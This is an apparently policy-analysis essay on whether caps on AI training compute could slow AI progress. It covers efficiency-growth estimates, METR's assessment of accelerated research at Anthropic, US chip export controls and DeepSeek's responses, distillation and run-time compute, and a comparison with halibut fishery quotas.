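Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Some of the lower ones use pretraining loss, which, unlike test scores, leaves out the effects of later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the gap isn't purely a gain in efficiency, but an estimate based on pretraining loss would leave it out completely.

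Test scores can also exaggerate progress. Developers tune newer models to popular tests, and questions from those tests leak into the training text. A later, smaller model may then match an older one on the test but do worse on most other tasks.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that imply required compute halves every six to eight months. Two concern training, but the third concerns the cost of running a model and mostly reflects distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If a cap prevented developers from building larger models, they could keep distilling existing ones, but this source of progress would eventually run out.

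The calculations are also sensitive to their assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of these assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI adds that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

To test the contribution of data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with 10¹⁹ FLOP each, a millionth of the European threshold. They compared designs from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to the much newer OLMo 2, including changes in how models represent word order and how training adjusts their parameters. Their datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a 2025 collection. Newer collections draw on far more of the internet, and their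 makers use trained filters to pick out text that improves a model.

The newer data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the newer designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is below the usual range, which may be due to the size of the models. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP probably undervalues designs that mainly help large runs, such as the transformer. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that model design mattered much less than data.

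Still, if data plays a large role, it would be harder to keep a compute cap effective by restricting research. Limits on work on new model designs wouldn't affect data, and anyone can download the open collections. But some gains from data can happen only once. A developer that has already moved from a small selection of web pages to most of the internet can't do so again, though it can still improve its filters or pay people to write new material.

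### How long a cut lasts

If producers get g times as much from each unit of input every year, and a regulator leaves them with a fraction f of what they used before, they return to their old output after

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g) years

If half the input is left and the gain is 2.6% a year, this is ln(2) / ln(1.026), or 27 years. The table shows the results for other rates and for a cut of 90%.

| Gain each year | After losing half the input | After losing 90% |
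|---|---|---|
| Fishing, 2% | 35 years | 116 years |
| Fishing, 2.6% | 27 years | 90 years |
| Fishing, 3.2% | 22 years | 73 years |
| AI, 1.9 times (small models, 2019 to 2025) | 13 months | 3.6 years |
| AI, 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| AI, 60 times | 2 months | 6.7 months |

A fisheries manager who ignores ordinary creep can therefore expect a limit on days to keep working for years, unless owners respond by putting more capital into their boats. A compute regulator would have much less time. Barnett similarly concludes from the same range of rates that a government wanting to hold back AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as compute.

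The regulator could lower the cap on a schedule, as Pope suggests managers do with fishing days. To offset a threefold efficiency gain each year, it would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and fishing industries have fought much smaller cuts. A cap that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and runs that were legal and routine when the law passed would become illegal a year or two later.

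The table understates the effect of a cap because it measures only how long developers take to return to their starting point, and without a cap they would have advanced in that time. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year while efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute would then rise by a factor of 12 in the first year. If a cap halves compute and holds it there, effective compute after a year is 1.5 times its original level, an eighth of what it would have been. Developers under the cap would need almost three years to get as far as they would otherwise have got in one. On these numbers, a fixed cap would more than halve the speed of progress but wouldn't stop it.

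### Whether the gains would continue under a cap

The main objection to these calculations is that a cap which also covered experiments could slow efficiency growth and so last longer than the table implies.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools speed up engineering work by a factor of 1.6 but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because research also needs compute for experiments. A July note on Anthropic's researchers (METR, 2026) includes a guess that research and development would double in speed once AI tools made each researcher about 3.5 times as productive.

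As a rough calculation, the METR guess implies weights of about 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in research, if the elasticity of substitution is 1. Halving the compute for experiments would then slow research by 27%, and efficiency would increase by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 3. If developers also lost half their training compute, efficiency gains would make up for that loss in 10 months rather than 7.6. Even if halving the compute for experiments halved the speed of research, this would take only 15 months.

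If a deeper cut took away 90% of developers' compute for both experiments and training, research would run at about a third of its former speed. Developers would then need almost six years to regain their old capability, compared with 2.1 years if research did not slow. So the objection is weak for a mild cap but fairly strong for a severe one, provided that the cap also covers experiments.

The other version of the objection is that some efficiency gains depend on the size of training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the measured efficiency progress would then come from running old ideas at a larger scale,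 and that part would end if training runs stopped growing.

How much efficiency growth a cap would end depends on how people measure efficiency. Comparing today's methods with those of ten years ago at today's scale counts all the gains that came from growth in scale. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead test each improvement every few months, at close to their current scale, so their figures include little of those gains. If so, most of the efficiency growth they measure would continue under a cap that held training runs at their present size.

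A cap that forced developers back to smaller runs would have a larger effect, because they would lose some of the benefit of methods they already had. In Davidson's example, if the benefit grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold cut would reduce effective compute about 13-fold. If efficiency tripled each year, developers would recover the additional loss beyond the tenfold cut in about three months.

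### Faster progress at Anthropic

Davidson's case against a strict compute bottleneck rests on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR examined the company's test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's compute was still growing, but faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

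METR's estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thinks AI assistance may account for about 80% of the current acceleration. However, Anthropic's staff disagreed about its importance, and AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently.

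For overall progress to go twice as fast without faster growth in compute, efficiency would have to grow much more than twice as fast. In the earlier example, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. To make two years of progress in one, developers would need effective compute to grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. Compute would still grow only fourfold, so efficiency would have to grow 36-fold. At that rate, developers would offset a halving of compute in a little over two months. The calculation assumes that scores rise by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, which may not be true.

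The result is also very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. At 1.4, the same calculation gives an efficiency gain of about eightfold a year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also warns that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the tests, and that the company's comparatively slow progress before October 2025 makes the later pace look more impressive.

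It is also open to dispute whether the change was a one-off jump or a lasting rise in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, but that unreleased models are not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. A one-off jump from a larger model would be little evidence about efficiency, whereas a lasting rise in speed would weaken a cap year after year.

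### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, as a possible basis for limits on AI development. It tested them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

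Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better data or better algorithms, so the curve alone can't show which of them caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, proposes an undramatic explanation in which OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and put its spare compute to use, all within a few months. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw treats this explanation as the default but doesn't insist that it is correct.

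OpenAI's earlier results fit this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while reasoning and other later stages of training produced nearly all the progress. A steep fall after such a long pause could come from OpenAI applying improvements it had accumulated, in which case the slope should flatten once it has used them.

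The bend may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and during the period it changed how its models split text into tokens, which can shift the scores. Broader capability indexes don't show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

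If gw is right, the episode is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development but stronger evidence that a cap could build up an overhang. OpenAI's pretraining runs made little progress for two years, for reasons unrelated to regulation, but its researchers kept finding improvements. When larger runs became possible again, those improvements took effect almost at once. A temporary cap on large training runs might have a similar result. The comparison is loose because OpenAI could still buy chips and run experiments freely, which a broad cap would restrict.

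### Two ways a fixed threshold drifts

The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP showed that a fixed threshold covers more ordinary developers as training runs grow, while a growing number of capable models fall below it as methods improve.

The table shows both changes from the day a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect. The middle columns give the compute needed to match a model that was exactly at the threshold that day. The last column shows a mid-sized developer whose largest run starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows fourfold a year.

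| Years later | To match the original model, at 3 times a year | To match the original model, at 60 times a year | The mid-sized developer's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The mid-sized developer crosses the threshold after about 20 months. By then many larger companies are far ahead of it, so it can fairly complain that a rule meant for the frontier now applies to everyone. But even at the slower rate of efficiency growth, its second-year model uses about 14 times the compute then needed to match a model that was at the threshold when the law began. If lawmakers chose 10²⁵ because they thought such a model might be dangerous, the rule should cover this developer, and its real fault is that it misses others who can now match that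 model with only a ninth of the threshold compute.

Magic's results suggest how large that gap has already become. Its run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro used about half as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, or about one-sixtieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, still well below the threshold. That model reached a lower loss than any publicly available base model. A low loss doesn't make a model dangerous, and later training would add to the compute used. But a regulator who looked only at compute would have had no reason to examine either model.

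Boat-length rules go out of date in the same way, but much more slowly. If fishing power grows 2.6% a year, a new boat just under Britain's 10-metre threshold would catch about 30% more than one of the same length built ten years earlier.

Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run would need, which concerns Barnett as much as the threshold itself. Barnett's plan for restraining AI relies on governments gathering large clusters of chips into data centres they can monitor. If a model needs 10,000 chips for three months today, and efficiency grows threefold each year, the same three-month run will need about 1,100 chips in two years and about 40 in five. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics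 chip.

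## How AI developers have responded to scarce computing power

No government has yet put a binding cap on training compute. The closest thing to a trial of one began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have since used compute more sparingly, rented chips abroad and trained their models on the output of American models. They have stayed fairly close behind the leading American companies.

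Export controls differ from a cap in two ways. A Chinese developer may train a model of any size if it can find the chips, and its American rivals face no limit.

### Chips redesigned around the rules

The first rules covered a chip only if it exceeded a certain processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of these links matters because a large training run is spread across thousands of chips that constantly share results.

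Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with links running at 400 gigabytes a second. It then offered the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed for AI work but cut link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Nvidia's engineers reduced link speed, which the rule measured, and kept most of the chips' other capabilities, much as British Columbia's naval architects enlarged fish holds without changing a boat's official tonnage.

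In October 2023 American officials dropped the condition on links between chips and began judging chips by total processing performance and performance per unit area of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a model is generating an answer, so the H20 was poor for training models but good for running them. Officials began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented a few months later.

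Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide. Officials would need to know who ends up using a chip, notice when dealers divert it through a third country, and stop Chinese companies from renting equivalent compute or pooling weaker chips.

### How DeepSeek economised

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. According to its technical report of December 2024, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It also limited how many machines handled each token, which reduced the traffic between machines.

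Another of DeepSeek's choices was a direct response to the export rules. Developers often split the calculations in each layer of a model among neighbouring chips, which requires fast links. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, DeepSeek's engineers explained that they avoided splitting layers this way during training because the H800's links were too slow.

The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Meta had used about 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, which have faster links between them. V3 matched or beat that model on most of DeepSeek's tests.

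*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes how DeepSeek continued to economise on computing power in 2026. The table applies the earlier rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, to the parameters each model actually uses.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training text | Approximate pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
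| V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Before the later stages of training, V4-Flash beats V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests, although it took about a quarter less compute than V3. DeepSeek also reduced the compute needed to process long texts. With a million tokens of text to consider, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute as V3.2 for each new token. V4 drops V3's limit on the number of machines that handle each token because DeepSeek found another way to divide the work efficiently.

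V4-Pro's pretraining used about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that leading models now need. That is just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though later training and calculations that the rule of thumb omits could bring the total above it. There is no sign that DeepSeek chose the size with the threshold in mind.

Fortune (2026) suggests that export controls may have helped Chinese developers by forcing them to make their models more efficient, which let them cut prices. That is plausible for the methods DeepSeek built around the H800. It is harder to show for other efficiency gains, because companies with plenty of chips also save money by training and running efficient models, and most of the innovations in V3 came from outside DeepSeek.

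### Renting chips in other countries

For several years, US rules restricted chip shipments to China but largely left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign computing power that China could reach remotely in 2026 at the equivalent of about a million H100 chips and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

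Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Those data centres were vital for training its Kimi K3 model. Renting chips this way had become more popular after the United States cracked down on chip smuggling about a year earlier.

In November 2026, the United States restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, wants to prevent companies from getting around them through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The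 rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Existing data centres have 90 days to comply. Moonshot has already abandoned a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

Regulators therefore spent four years extending limits from one feature of a chip to its overall performance and then to its location. A cap on training compute would probably need similar revisions. But a regulator that counted operations would avoid the first problem, because slower links between chips do not change how many operations a training run takes.

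### How severe the shortage is

Despite these responses, Chinese developers remain short of compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images to identify and measure the cooling equipment, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. It then uses Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings hold.

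Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a central estimate of the Horinger data centre's capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The report projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger or slightly larger.

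As a rough estimate, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a site the size of Horinger could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about four days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take it about a year, compared with less than a month at Colossus 2. The shortage therefore does little to stop developers from repeating DeepSeek's published runs, but it makes the largest American runs much harder to match. It also limits how many experiments developers can run and how many customers they can serve.

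China can't quickly make up the difference with its own chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then the weaker performance of each chip would increasingly hold Huawei back.

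Chinese chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI describes it as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. They can still use domestic chips, but at a higher cost. DeepSeek worked with Huawei to make V4 run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on Huawei hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

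Some of the shortage comes from China's own policy, so the shortage can't be attributed to American rules alone. Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy domestic ones, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would stop selling to China altogether.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the lag differ because they use different tests and dates. Epoch AI tracks the best American and Chinese models on its capability index. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a US government test, and Import AI (2026) reports one by Britain's AI Security Institute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that models with public weights took to match leading closed models' earlier scores.

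| Estimate | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tests combined | About 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning tests | About 3 to 6 months |
| Import AI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

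When the leaders are improving quickly, a short lag can mean a large gap in ability. In the Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 祁 (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading American model scores 65. The Kimi model ranked fourth in the world before the firm added harder tasks to the index in October, and now ranks twelfth.

The lag is shorter than the chip shortage alone would suggest. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a developer with a fourteenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would be about 13 months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months. The comparison is rough, because the largest data centres are an imperfect guide to how much compute each developer uses, but it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for part of the shortage.

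Chinese developers have relied partly on the United States for their progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, the output of American models, purchased training tasks, and espionage or returning staff. They argue that what matters for a slowdown is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies held back.

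If every developer faced the same cap, none could learn from a more advanced rival with unlimited compute, so China's record probably makes a worldwide cap look weaker than it would be. That record is a better guide to a cap in one country, whose developers could keep learning from competitors elsewhere. Even for that case, we don't know how long China's lag behind the United States would have been without export controls. American companies were already ahead when the controls began, so some of the lag would probably exist anyway.

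### Running a model for longer

A developer short of training compute can train a smaller model and run it longer on each question. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023 that developers could often cut training compute by about 90% if they used 10 to 100 times as much compute each time they ran the model. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which extra run-time compute reduces the training requirement from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴.

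DeepSeek's two V4 models are a more recent example. V4-Flash took about 26% as much pretraining compute as V4-Pro, but gets comparable results on reasoning tests when it can write more tokens before answering. It also matches V4-Pro on some tests of longer tasks that require tools, but does worse on the hardest of these. It stores fewer facts because it has fewer parameters. Run-time compute therefore substitutes well for training compute in reasoning but poorly in factual knowledge.

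Whether V4-Flash saves compute overall depends on how often people use it. By the earlier rule of thumb, pretraining it takes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP less than pretraining V4-Pro. Suppose V4-Pro writes 10,000 tokens for each answer and V4-Flash needs 100,000 to do as well. V4-Flash uses less compute per token, but each answer would still take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP more. After about 4.4 billion answers, this extra compute would exceed the savings from pretraining.

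A popular chatbot might use up those savings within days or weeks. A company that kept the model for its own research could take much longer, and someone who wanted help with a single attack would hardly notice the extra cost. A cap on training could therefore worsen services for the general public more than it limited a few determined users.

The largest amounts of run-time compute still require many chips. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute on a question, users may need the large clusters that a regulator already monitors. The regulator would have to monitor how people run models as well as how developers train them.

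### Learning from a larger model

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, reduces the compute that the second model needs. DeepSeek tested this in its January 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on examples that came mostly from R1. R1, which is about 20 times larger, solved 80%.

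The small model took little compute to train, but only because DeepSeek had already trained R1. A cap that counted only the final training run would greatly understate the compute behind such a model. Developers can also use one large model to train any number of small ones, which spreads the compute used to train the large model across all of them.

The most useful current estimate of distillation's value comes from DeepSeek's staff. According to Parekh, researchers there said in internal discussions in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones. They thought the gap could widen to nine months if Chinese developers could no longer learn from American models at all. On these figures, distillation is worth three to six months of progress. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that is equivalent to having about 1.9 to 3.5 times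 as much effective compute. The estimate is informal, and the researchers may have had reasons to stress how much they depended on American models.

Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the most recent frontier models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may partly explain the gap. If an American model refuses to help with hacking, for example, its output will contain little about hacking that a Chinese model could learn from.

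The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI started policing distillation of their models much more aggressively in September 2026, and Chinese researchers say the companies give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Regulators may limit distillation more effectively by restricting access to the best models than by counting the compute of developers who distill them.

### Cheap further training

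Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveys such improvements and others that change only how people use a model. Most raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When further training was necessary, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

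A more recent example is R1, which DeepSeek built by adding reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. The company later reported that this took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the time it had spent training V3. V3 solved 39% of the problems from the mathematics competition, about half as many as R1. Some of R1's advantage comes from run-time compute, because it writes much longer answers. The extra training taught it to use that compute well.

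California's SB 53 counts further training towards its compute limit, but this makes little difference if the further training adds only 5% to the total. A model well below the limit would stay below it even as it became much more capable. The regulator would have to test the model again after each major change, since the amount of compute would be a poor indicator of the gain in capability.

Further training may not always need so little compute. Much of the early gain came from methods that had received little investment, and the first improvements to such methods often need the least compute. In 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If developers need ever more compute for further training, a limit on total training compute will restrict it more effectively.

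### Which discoveries a cap would have blocked

These substitutes help developers who already have good methods, but a cap that also covered experiments could prevent them from discovering new methods. Barnett examined this possibility in July 2025, using the 36 innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 described earlier in the discussion of economic theory.

For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that first described it, added up the compute used to train every model in its experiments, and noted how powerful the hardware was. The innovations included new model designs, better ways of preparing text, and methods for spreading a training run over many chips. Barnett then asked how many of the original experiments would have stayed within each of two kinds of cap, one on the total number of operations a researcher may use in a given period and one on how much hardware a researcher may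 have.

Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of the innovations, much like the eight-chip hardware cap mentioned earlier. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the European threshold.

The two caps affect different kinds of research:

| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
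| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than one |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | About 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Splits a model's parameters, and other numbers that training must store, among many chips | Negligible | About 50 |

Any reasonable cap on operations would have allowed the development of ZeRO, because its inventors needed only short tests. But those tests needed many chips at once, so the hardware cap would have stopped them. FlashAttention's experiments needed many more operations but little hardware. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform all of those operations in a little over two days.

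Caps may affect future research more, because the number of operations needed for the more compute-intensive innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval, 1.9 to 3.4). The power of the hardware used for them roughly doubled each year. Computing power per dollar rose by only about 30% a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow research, but it would be between a hundredth and a tenth of what frontier developers used in 2025.

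The study counts innovations without measuring how much each one improved AI. A cap would slow progress by much more than half if the blocked half included the most valuable discoveries, and by much less if it included mostly minor ones. Barnett proposes measuring the value of each innovation as a next step. The sample also leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all improvements to later training, which have become far more important since V3.

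Each paper also builds on earlier research, but the study counts only the final experiment. A cap might have allowed that experiment but blocked an earlier one that inspired it. However, a cap would push researchers towards ideas that need less compute, much as the H800's slow links redirected DeepSeek's work.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow research on algorithms dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. DeepSeek's record is consistent with the second conclusion. But its researchers had more than 2,000 chips, and the stricter hardware cap would allow only eight, so their success doesn't show what researchers could achieve under that cap.

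## What happened when fisheries moved to catch quotas

Moving to catch quotas can mean setting a total allowable catch for the whole fleet, or also dividing that total among individual fishers. Managers of the Pacific halibut fisheries in British Columbia and Alaska took these steps years apart, so we can see the effect of each. While the fleet shared a single limit, boats raced each other for the fish. The race ended almost at once when each owner received a share.

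### Halibut under a shared limit

In 1979 the Canadian government issued 435 halibut licences in British Columbia, although only about 300 boats were fishing for halibut at the time. Fishers with little history in the fishery had protested and appealed until they got licences too. Managers also set a total catch each year and closed the season when the fleet reached it. Squires, Jeon and colleagues (2010), in *Controlling excess capacity in common-pool resource industries*, list what happened next:

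| Year | Season (days) | Active boats | Catch (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 65 | 333 | 5.7 |
| 1985 | 22 | 363 | 9.6 |
| 1990 | 6 | 435 | 8.6 |
| 1991, first individual quotas | 214 | 433 | 7.2 |
| 1993, quotas become tradable | 245 | 351 | 10.6 |
| 1996 | 245 | 281 | 9.5 |

In 1990 the fleet landed about 16 times as much halibut per day of open season as it had in 1980, with only 31% more boats. Some of that increase may have come from more plentiful fish, but owners had also taken on more crew and fished for more hours each day. Managers responded by restricting boat length and gear, and the season kept getting shorter.

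Short seasons also make a large fleet necessary. Suppose the limit is 10 million pounds and one boat can land 2,000 pounds a day. About 20 boats could take the whole catch in 245 days, but taking it in six days would require more than 800. Owners can't stay out of the race, because fishers who refuse to compete in such a fishery see their share of the catch shrink steadily, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

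Alaska's halibut fishery was open to almost anyone who applied for a licence, and the race to fish there became even more extreme. By the early 1990s, the season in many areas was two or three 24-hour openings. EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* reports that the commercial fleet landed the year's limit, about 43 million pounds, in a few days. Crews went out in bad weather because they had no other chance to fish. Processors received a year's supply at once and froze most of it.

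The fleet also sometimes exceeded the shared limit because managers could not keep track of such a short season, according to Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski's review of Alaska's programme after 20 years, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*.

Alaska's halibut fleet was far larger than halibut alone required, but the waste was smaller than a season of a few days suggests. Most of the boats and gear caught other species for the rest of the year, according to another FAO report.

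### Giving each boat a share

In 1990 a majority of British Columbia's halibut fishers voted for individual quotas. The government gave the quotas to boat owners for free, using a formula based on each boat's size and its best catch in the previous four years. In 1991, the first year of the quotas, the season grew from six days to 214.

The number of boats hardly changed in the first two years, because an owner could sell quota only together with the boat and its licence. In 1993 the government let licence holders trade quota among themselves, within limits. The fleet shrank from 431 boats to 351 in one year and to 281 by 1996. Individual shares were enough to end the race to fish, but most of the surplus boats left only when owners could trade their shares separately from their boats.

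Squires, Jeon and colleagues also estimated how much halibut a boat could land in a day if its owner made full use of crew and fuel. Between 1988 and 1994 this daily capacity fell by 45% for small boats and 36% for large ones. The same boat landed less in a day because owners hired smaller crews and worked shorter days once the race was over, not because they removed that much equipment. The estimates also come from different boats in each year, with only 19 in the 1994 sample. The fall in the number of boats is firmer evidence that the fishery lost surplus capacity.

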